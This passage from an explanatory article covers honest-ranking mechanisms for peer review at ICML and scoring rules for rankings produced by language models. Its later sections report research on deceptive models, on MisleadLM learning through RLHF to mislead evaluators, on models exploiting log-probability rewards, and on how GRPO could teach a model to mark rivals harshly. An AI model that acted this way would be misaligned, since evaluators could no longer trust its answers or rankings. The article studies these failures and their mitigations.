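| Weak, weak, strong | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

By ranking a weak paper first, an author can shift points to it from a strong paper that would be accepted without them. Zhang, Schoenebeck and Su (2023), in *Eliciting Honest Information From Authors Using Sequential Review*, give an example with three papers in which a score of exactly 0 is enough for acceptance. If the author ranks the strong paper last, all three are accepted, and their total quality is 0. The conference would have accepted only the strong paper if it had ignored the ranking.

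#### Reviewing papers in the author's order

Zhang and colleagues propose sequential review as a solution. In the simplest version, the conference reviews an author's papers one at a time, in the order the author gave. After the first rejection, it rejects the remaining papers without reviewing them, so an author who ranks a weak paper first risks having all the others rejected too.

Consider two neighboring papers in the list. The better one has an acceptance chance of p₁ and is worth u₁ to the author if accepted. The other has a chance of p₂ and is worth u₂. The papers after them get a review only if both are accepted, which has the same probability in either order. Putting the better paper first therefore changes the author's expected payoff, given that the review gets that far, by

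p₁u₁(1 − p₂) − p₂u₂(1 − p₁)

Suppose a researcher ranks their own papers, and the papers are reviewed in that order until one is rejected. Swapping two adjacent papers to put the better one first never lowers the researcher's expected payoff if the better paper is at least as likely to be accepted and worth at least as much. Such swaps can turn any dishonest ranking into the honest one, so honesty is best. If one strong paper has a 90% chance of acceptance and two weak ones have 40% each, the honest order yields 1.40 acceptances on average, and putting the strong paper second yields 0.90.

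An author who had all three papers reviewed would expect 1.70 acceptances, so the simple version is harsh. Zhang and colleagues prove that gentler versions also work. The conference can give an author another chance after a rejection, with a probability that rises with the rejected paper's score. It can also keep a pool of credit that good reviews increase and bad ones reduce, and stop reviewing when the pool falls below zero. With the pool, honesty is best if the credit for a review is an increasing, convex function of its score.

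Small changes can break the guarantee. Suppose the conference reviews papers in pairs and moves on to the next pair only if it accepts at least one of the two. An author with two outstanding papers and four borderline ones should put the outstanding papers in different pairs, which makes it almost certain that all six will be reviewed. Capping the credit pool causes a similar problem, because an author will hold back a strong paper until the pool has room for its credit.

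In simulations based on submissions to another machine learning conference, ICLR, from 2021 to 2023, sequential review matched the total quality of ordinary review with over 20% fewer reviews. The simulations assume that authors know their papers' exact quality. Sequential review also takes longer, since each paper has to wait for the one ranked above it. A conference can instead review all the papers at once and make only its decisions in sequence, which keeps the incentive to rank honestly but doesn't reduce the number of reviews.

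When a paper has several authors, Zhang and colleagues assign it to one of them and use only that person's ranking. A student's paper assigned to the student's supervisor could then go unread because reviewers disliked another of the supervisor's papers.

#### Best-paper awards

Awards are less of a problem for honest ranking than acceptances. In *Recommending Best Paper Awards for ML/AI Conferences via the Isotonic Mechanism*, Wen, Su and colleagues (2026) prove that if each author can nominate only one paper, honesty is best whenever a higher adjusted score is never worse for the author, even if the author's utility is not convex.

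This follows from the string in the earlier proof. The string's first slope is the author's highest adjusted score, and the true order makes that slope at least as large as any other order does, whatever the errors. In the example with scores of 2, −1 and −1, an honest author's best paper keeps its score of 2, but a lie lowers the highest adjusted score to 0.5 or 0. The lie moves points to the author's other papers, which doesn't help an author who has only one chance at the prize.

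If authors can nominate several papers, the theorem again needs convexity. Wen and colleagues checked for it in past data from ICLR and NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference. The chance of winning an award rose more and more steeply with the score, as convexity requires, while the chance of acceptance leveled off near certainty. They apply the method only after the conference has decided which papers to accept. If the conference also used the ranking for acceptances, authors would again have a reason to put a borderline paper first.

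### Author rankings at ICML

In *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked authors at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) to rank their own submissions just after the 2023 deadline. They received 1,342 rankings covering 2,592 of the 6,538 submissions. They told authors that the rankings would not affect any decision, so authors had nothing to gain by lying. The experiment can therefore show whether honest rankings are informative, but not whether the Isotonic Mechanism makes authors honest. When asked, 59.4% said they would probably give the same ranking if it affected decisions.

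The rankings were informative, but only modestly so for any one author. Papers that authors ranked highest had an average review score of 4.80 and an acceptance rate of 38%, compared with 4.50 and 26% for those they ranked lowest. For 42% of authors, the lowest-ranked paper scored at least as high as the highest-ranked one.

Su and colleagues tested the adjustment on one randomly chosen review per paper and compared the result with the average of that paper's other reviews. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rejoinder*, report that the mean squared error fell from 2.55 to 2.17 for authors who ranked two papers, and from 2.16 to 1.00 for the two authors who ranked 17 papers each. These errors include noise in the comparison reviews, so the percentage improvement in estimating a paper's expected score was larger. The expected score is what reviewers would think on average, which may differ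 from the paper's real quality.

A follow-up used citations as another measure. Su and Su report in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that papers that authors ranked highest received twice as many citations over 16 months as those they ranked lowest. The difference held for both accepted and rejected papers, and the authors' rankings predicted citations better than review scores did. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, authors had ranked 17 highest. That proportion is less striking because most lists were short, and ties aside, up to about half of the papers could be first on somebody's list. Authors may also promote their favorite papers more, which would raise citations whether or not they had judged quality well.

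#### Flagging papers in 2026

ICML 2026 was the first edition to use the rankings in its review process. It received 24,661 submissions, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026). In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, program chairs Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues announced that they would use self-rankings to flag papers that might need more attention from area chairs, who oversee the reviews and recommend decisions.

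Su and Su describe how the conference used the rankings, which were optional. It computed adjusted scores from each coauthor's ranking and averaged them for each paper. It then sorted papers into a few categories by the size of the gap between the adjusted score and the reviewers' score. Area chairs saw each paper's category but not whether the adjustment was up or down. They could recruit another reviewer or reread the reviews.

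The truthfulness theorem doesn't cover this use, because it assumes that authors benefit from the adjusted score itself. Here, a gap in either direction only brings more scrutiny. Suppose an author's papers score 7 and 5, and the author ranked the weaker one first. Both adjusted scores become 6, so both papers show a gap of 1. If the stronger paper is safe, the author gains a second look at the weaker one at little risk. But authors can't be sure that a second look will help, and they must submit their rankings before seeing the scores.

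Su and colleagues note that averaging over coauthors doesn't generally guarantee truthfulness, even when the adjusted scores count directly. Other methods, such as using only the longest ranking for each group of papers, do guarantee it under certain conditions. ICML chose averaging because it had reduced errors the most in earlier studies where authors had no reason to lie.

#### The debate over strategy and fairness

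In a published discussion of the 2023 experiment, commentators described several ways authors might misreport once rankings counted. Wang and Ren pointed out that authors may favor their first-author papers. Others, including Koyejo and Haupt, expected senior researchers to favor papers by graduating students. Several described how authors could use a safe paper to lift a borderline one. Wang and Shi added that because conferences recur every year, authors can learn what works, as the students in the grading game did.

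Sequential review doesn't remove the motive to favor a student. For example, a supervisor's best paper might have a 50% chance of acceptance and a student's a 40% chance. The supervisor then does better by putting the student's paper first if they value its acceptance more than 1.5 times as much as their own paper's. The proof that authors will rank honestly assumes that better papers are worth at least as much to the author as worse ones.

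In their rejoinder, Su and colleagues accept that real incentives are more complex than those in their model. They argue that flagging papers for attention creates weaker and less predictable incentives than using adjusted scores to decide acceptance, and that conferences should start with such low-stakes uses. This is a reasonable defense of the 2026 policy, but it relies on the rankings having modest consequences, not on the theorem. They also agree that only experiments in which rankings have consequences can show how authors will behave.

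The discussants' other main concern was fairness. Longer rankings reduce errors more, which may favor senior researchers with many papers over junior ones with two or three. Authors with a single paper can't submit a ranking. Su and colleagues reply that although only 24% of authors at ICML 2023 had more than one submission, 77% of the papers had at least one such author. They add that a more accurate score doesn't clearly help or hurt the author, since it can be lower or higher.

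As a remedy, they also tested dividing long lists by topic and adjusting the scores separately within each topic. The error for the two authors with 17 papers then rose from 1.00 to 1.35, while the error for authors with two papers fell from 2.17 to 2.10. Overall, the adjustment still reduced the mean squared error by about 21%. Separate rankings within fixed groups also preserve the incentive for honesty under Su's original assumptions.

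Su and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that a randomized experiment on the effect of ranking length was under way at ICML and that they expected to report findings later that year. No results appear to have been published by early December. The 2023 data can serve as a baseline for those results. If authors began to rank strategically in 2026, their rankings should predict reviews and citations less well than in 2023, although a change in which authors chose to take part could have the same effect.

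## Rankings produced by AI systems

A company can have a language model, instead of a person, rank the four answers. It can then use a scoring rule to influence the model's rankings, either by training the model on its scores so that high-scoring rankings become more likely, or by describing the rule in the prompt without changing the model.

### Training rewards and stated incentives

Under an incentive-compatible scoring rule, the honest ranking has the highest expected score. In training, the reward favors that ranking whether or not the model could explain the rule. But training can only reinforce rankings that the model sometimes produces, and it may end before the model settles on the honest one. The training method may also alter the score.

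A scoring rule stated in a prompt works as an incentive only if the model can work out which ranking scores best and already tends to respond to offers of points. Even if points have no effect on the model, stating that the score depends on expected usefulness can help by telling it which criterion to use.

In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a proper scoring rule in both the instructions and the training of a language model, GLM-4.5-Air, that searched the news and forecast events. They told the model that a proper scoring rule would be used to score its forecasts and that it would lose points for overconfidence. Before training, the model's top choice was right 41.6% of the time, compared with 22.9% for uniform guessing. But its Brier penalty was 0.731, only slightly better than the 0.771 for giving every outcome the same probability. Training on the Brier score raised its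 accuracy to 50.5% and cut the penalty to 0.626. Ye and colleagues report no test without the warning about overconfidence, so the warning's effect is unknown, but even with it the model had a lot of room to improve through training.

Better probability estimates contributed more to the improvement than better research did. The trained model's penalty was about 0.06 lower than the untrained model's when both read the same articles, and 0.035 lower when neither read any. The trained model also found more useful articles, which lowered the penalty of each model that read them by 0.011 to 0.016.

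### Training models to rank

According to *A Survey of Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026), recent models that reorder search results are mostly trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), but their rewards differ. GRPO samples several responses to a prompt, scores them and subtracts the group's average score from each score. Training then makes responses that scored above average more likely and those below average less likely. The standard version also divides each difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

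Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *REARANK*, used GRPO to train a model with 7 billion parameters. They had graded results for only 179 queries, but made about 12,000 training examples by drawing many random sets of 20 results for each query. Most of the reward was the improvement in NDCG over the initial order, as a share of the largest possible improvement, and the rest was for using the right format. They compared their model with Rank-R1, a model of the same size whose reward depends only on naming the best result.

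| Model | NDCG on 2019 test | NDCG on 2020 test | Average NDCG on seven other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.3 | 62.7 | 50.1 |
| Rank-R1 | 72.7 | 68.5 | 53.3 |
| REARANK | 74.2 | 70.0 | 54.6 |

REARANK did worse than the untrained model on one of the seven other datasets (35.2 against 37.4). The comparison with Rank-R1 doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because Rank-R1 picks one result at a time while REARANK orders a whole list. *ConFit v3* (2026) reports that REARANK's method also did better at matching résumés to jobs, and attributes this to its training task being closer to how the model is later used.

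Two rewards can favor the same ranking and still train a model differently. *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) compares a pure NDCG reward with one that averages NDCG and a fixed bonus for getting the right item into the top ten. Both give higher places more weight, so both favor listing the ten most likely items in order of likelihood. The pure NDCG reward worked better. A likely reason is that averaging in the bonus halves the gain from moving the right item from second place to first (0.18 instead of 0.37), which weakens the signal about order within the top ten.

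REARANK's reward can also change which ranking is best. Suppose the initial order is A, B, C, only one result is relevant, and the model gives B a 45% chance of being relevant and C a 55% chance. Expected NDCG is highest with C first. The initial order already scores 0.63 if B is relevant and 0.50 if C is, so the largest possible improvement is 0.37 or 0.50. REARANK divides the actual improvement by this maximum, which gives more weight to the case where B is relevant. The order B, C, A therefore has an expected reward of 0.59, compared with 0.55 for C, B, A. When the model is unsure, this reward favors results that were already near the top.

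*ERank* (2025) describes a model that scores results one at a time but is rewarded for where the relevant ones appear in the sorted list. *Ranking-aware Reinforcement Learning for Ordinal Ranking* (2026) bases its reward on Kendall tau and adds a bonus when the model's ranking matches the order of the numbers it predicts. These two rewards can conflict because the best ranking under Kendall tau sometimes differs from the order of the items' expected ranks.

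### How group training changes a score

Ye and colleagues prove that if each response's score depends only on that response and the outcome, subtracting the group's average preserves the direction of the expected update. A proper score therefore remains proper after the subtraction.

Dividing by the standard deviation can remove the incentive for an honest ordering. In the earlier example, there is a 40% chance that A has a gain of 3 and B has none, and a 60% chance that A has none and B has a gain of 1. DCG favors A first, because that order scores 1.11 more than the other in the first case and only 0.37 less in the second. But in any group that contains both orders, the standard deviation is three times as large in the first case. Dividing by it makes the two cases count equally, so training favors B first, which scores higher 60% of the time.

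Ye and colleagues give a general formula for large groups. Training behaves as if each outcome's probability were proportional to

actual probability / (standard deviation of the scores under that outcome + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The distortion disappears only if the standard deviation is the same under every outcome.

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found that standard GRPO can badly distort a model's probabilities because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. They simulated yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own chance of a "yes." Standard GRPO trained their model to report the highest available probability for every category above 50% and the lowest for every category below. Categories with chances of 60% and 95% received the same report, so their order was lost. The model's accuracy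 was 75% with or without the division, but the division lowered its AUC from 0.82 to 0.75. When they trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to predict the results of gene experiments, the division lowered the AUC from 0.72 to 0.69.

The effect also appears in larger models. When Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air on the logarithmic score, adding the division raised its Brier penalty from 0.687 to 0.779 but did not significantly change its accuracy. The increase was about as large when they trained on the Brier score, but roughly half of it came from unusable forecasts, which rose from 3 to 121 out of 3,188.

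#### Replacing scores with places

In *GOPO*, Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) discard the size of the scores. The best response in each group gets 2, the worst gets −2, and the rest get evenly spaced values in between. They reason that reward models learn which response is better more reliably than how much better it is. In a summarization test, their model reached ordinary GRPO's final validation reward earlier in training. At that point, it won 52% of comparisons with the final GRPO model.

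Converting scores to ranks is safe when the scores are fixed numbers from a reward model, as they were in these tests, because the conversion keeps their order. If the scores depend on an uncertain outcome, the conversion turns training into a winner-take-all contest that rewards exaggeration, as forecasting contests do. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) describes another side effect, in which a correct response counts as bad because the rest of its group did even better.

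#### Scores that depend on the group

Even subtracting the group's average score causes problems if a response's score depends on the other responses in the group. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model to answer survey questions with the same mix of opinions as a country's population. Each response's reward was twice the share of people who gave that answer, minus a penalty for matching other responses in its group. The average reward is highest when the model's mix of answers matches the population's.

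Suppose 60% of people choose A, 40% choose B, and the model gives two responses at a time. If the responses match, both get the same reward, so subtracting the average leaves zero for each, and the penalty for matching never affects training. If they differ, A gets 1.2 and B gets 0.8, so training makes A more likely until the model always answers A.

The experiment's results matched this calculation. The squared distance from the population's answers rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49 afterward with groups of two, but ended at 0.18 with groups of eight. Gao and colleagues then credited each response with its effect on the whole group's reward, which reduced the distance to 0.08 even with groups of two.

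A company would face the same problem if it rewarded a model's sampled rankings for agreeing with one another. In a group of two, both rankings always get the same agreement score, so that score would have no effect on training.

### Scoring answers by what they predict

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapt peer prediction to language models. Several models answer the same question. A separate model, which can be much smaller and which they call the expert, estimates the probability of one model's answer (the target) before and after seeing another model's answer (the source). The source earns

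score = log P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

If the source's answer raises the expert's estimate from 10% to 20%, the source earns log 2, or about 0.69, and if the answer lowers it from 10% to 5%, the source loses the same amount. The models take turns in each role, and their total scores determine the order of the answers. The models never rank anything, so this is only indirect evidence about how to elicit honest rankings from them.

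#### The equilibrium and its assumptions

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if all the models, including the expert, start with the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. The expert then interprets an honest answer correctly, and any other answer makes its predictions worse on average.

No other equilibrium gives a higher average score than honest reporting, because in equilibrium a source's average score measures how much information its reports share with the targets' reports, and distorting a report can't add information. But reversing every report can score just as well, as it can when raters are rewarded for agreement.

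The proof leaves out rounds in which a model is both source and target, but the basic algorithm as printed includes them. These rounds would reward surprising answers, so anyone using the method should drop them.

Real models don't all share the same beliefs, but under a second theorem, honesty is still approximately the best strategy if there are enough models and experts from the same population and their beliefs don't differ too much. Neither theorem covers collusion.

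#### Training with a very small expert

To test the score as a training reward, Qiu and colleagues first trained the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then tried to undo the effects of that training with 120,000 pairs of answers, each with a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer to the same question. The questions covered 85 subjects, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

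The expert had only 135 million parameters, but the training recovered most of the lost accuracy. It also worked better than training on direct ratings from a judge with 7 billion parameters.

The conditions were favorable because the answers came from four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, only one of which was told to deceive. The researchers also fixed the pairs in advance, so the model had little opportunity to discover answers that exploit the score. Models can exploit rewards based on log probabilities. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a model trained on such a reward to summarize information about users learned to keep the few details that made predictions confident and neglect the rest.

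#### Small experts and large judges

Qiu and colleagues also measured how well each method's scores correlated with whether answers were correct. The answers came from models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Correlation using peer prediction | Correlation using direct judging |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
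| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Direct judging improves with the judge's size, while peer prediction works best with a small expert. Qiu and colleagues suggest this is because a weak expert can't solve the question alone and has to rely on the source's answer, which increases the difference between a helpful source and a misleading one. Averaged by subject, peer prediction scores correlated with accuracy strongly in mathematics (0.80), hardly at all in the humanities (0.02), and negatively in general knowledge (−0.56). A company should therefore be cautious about using the method for matters of taste.

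The researchers also tested whether each method could tell honest models from deceptive ones. Judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than 100-fold. In one test, a 0.36-billion-parameter expert gave the honest version of a 3-billion-parameter model the higher score on 80% of questions. Size doesn't explain all the results, though. When the honest and deceptive models had 7 billion parameters, a 3-billion-parameter expert favored the honest one only 44% of the time, compared with 77% for an expert half its size and 74% for one with 7 billion.

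Peer prediction can also fail when too many models deceive. In a group of four with a 7-billion-parameter expert, the deceptive models scored higher than the honest ones once they made up half the group. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, the results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive, although switching from honesty to deception still generally lowered a model's score.

### Copies of one model as peers

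The Kendall tau score that Chen and colleagues propose for rankings relies on raters making independent errors, given the items' true qualities. Copies of a model tend to make the same errors, so a company that runs one model several times and treats the runs as separate raters would probably violate this assumption.

Suppose two raters each order a pair correctly 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree 58% of the time. Two copies of one AI rater that always give the same output agree every time, including the 30% of the time when both are wrong, so they get the full score for agreement however inaccurate they are. A majority vote of 25 such copies is still right only 70% of the time, while a majority vote of 25 independent raters would be right much more often.

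Misreporting can also score higher when copies of a model share an error. Suppose a model's first impression favors the longer answer, but further reasoning leads it to conclude that the shorter one is better. If 90% of its copies stop at the first impression, naming the longer answer scores higher because it matches more of them. Giving the answers random labels doesn't help, because the copies can still see how long each answer is.

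Using different models helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Qiu and colleagues repeated their deception test with honest and deceptive models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. Small experts again did well, so the method wasn't just rewarding copies for resembling each other. But the test doesn't show how often honest models from different families share a mistake.

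A company can use golden questions, whose answers it already knows, to measure how often models make the same errors. Two models that each get 30% of these questions wrong would both be wrong on about 9% if their errors were independent, and on 30% if their errors were identical.

### Biases of model judges

Language models that judge pairs of answers can have cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4-Turbo had such inconsistencies in all four combinations of models whose answers it judged. They were generally more common when the models were close in quality, and more common still when the older GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge. *ELSPR* (2025) notes that an earlier attempt to fix the problem with six prompts had limited success. These judges are now several generations old, so the results don't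 show how often current models have the same problem.

If a judge favors A over B, B over C, and C over A, the final ranking can depend on which pairs the company compares. Comparing A with B and B with C gives A, B, C, while comparing B with C and C with A gives B, C, A. Asking the judge for a full ranking hides this cycle but doesn't remove it from the judge's pairwise preferences.

A judge's choice can also depend on the order in which it sees the answers. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) addresses this problem for models that rank whole lists. Suppose a judge picks the better of two answers 85% of the time when it appears first and 55% when it appears second. Copies of the judge that see the answers in the same order share this bias. If each copy sees its own random order, the bias becomes independent noise, which a majority vote can reduce. Shuffling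 can't turn a preference for length or style into independent noise.

A model judging answers may favor its own because it recognizes them or because it repeats the mistakes that produced them. A model that makes an arithmetic error when writing an answer could easily make the same error when checking it. Hiding which model wrote each answer removes only the first cause. Keeping a model from judging its own answers removes both, unless the replacement judge is a closely related model with the same weaknesses.

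### Whether a model can have a stake

A model can be biased toward long answers or familiar mistakes without caring what happens to the ranking. For practical purposes, a model has a stake if its ranking changes with the consequences while the items, criterion and score stay the same. A company could test this by having a model rank the same answers many times, telling it in half the runs that the ranking is only for an archive and in the other half that it will decide which chatbot gets deployed. A consistent difference would suggest a stake, but it wouldn't settle whether the model wants anything in the way a person does.

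The deception experiments provide only indirect evidence. Most of the deceptive models were instructed or trained to deceive. Qiu and colleagues also tested MisleadLM, which learned to give misleading answers through ordinary RLHF, without being told to. This is evidence that rewarding a model for human approval can make it mislead the people evaluating it, but not that a model would distort a ranking to influence what happens afterward.

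A training method could accidentally give a model a stake in the marks it awards. Suppose a company samples four responses from a model, each containing an answer and marks out of ten for the other three answers, and rewards each response with the total marks its answer receives. If one response lowers each of its marks by one, its own reward stays the same, but the group's average reward falls by 0.75. GRPO subtracts that average from each reward, so the harsh response gains 0.75, and training would teach the model to mark harshly.

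Rankings avoid this problem. If the responses rank one another and earn Borda points, every ranking awards the same total number of points, so no response can change the group's average by misordering the others. Converting the points into places would bring back the motive to rank dishonestly, because a response could then rise by putting its closest rival last, as the students in the grading game did. Even without that motive, this reward does not favor an honest ranking over a random one, so the company would still have to score the rankings separately, for example against later outcomes.
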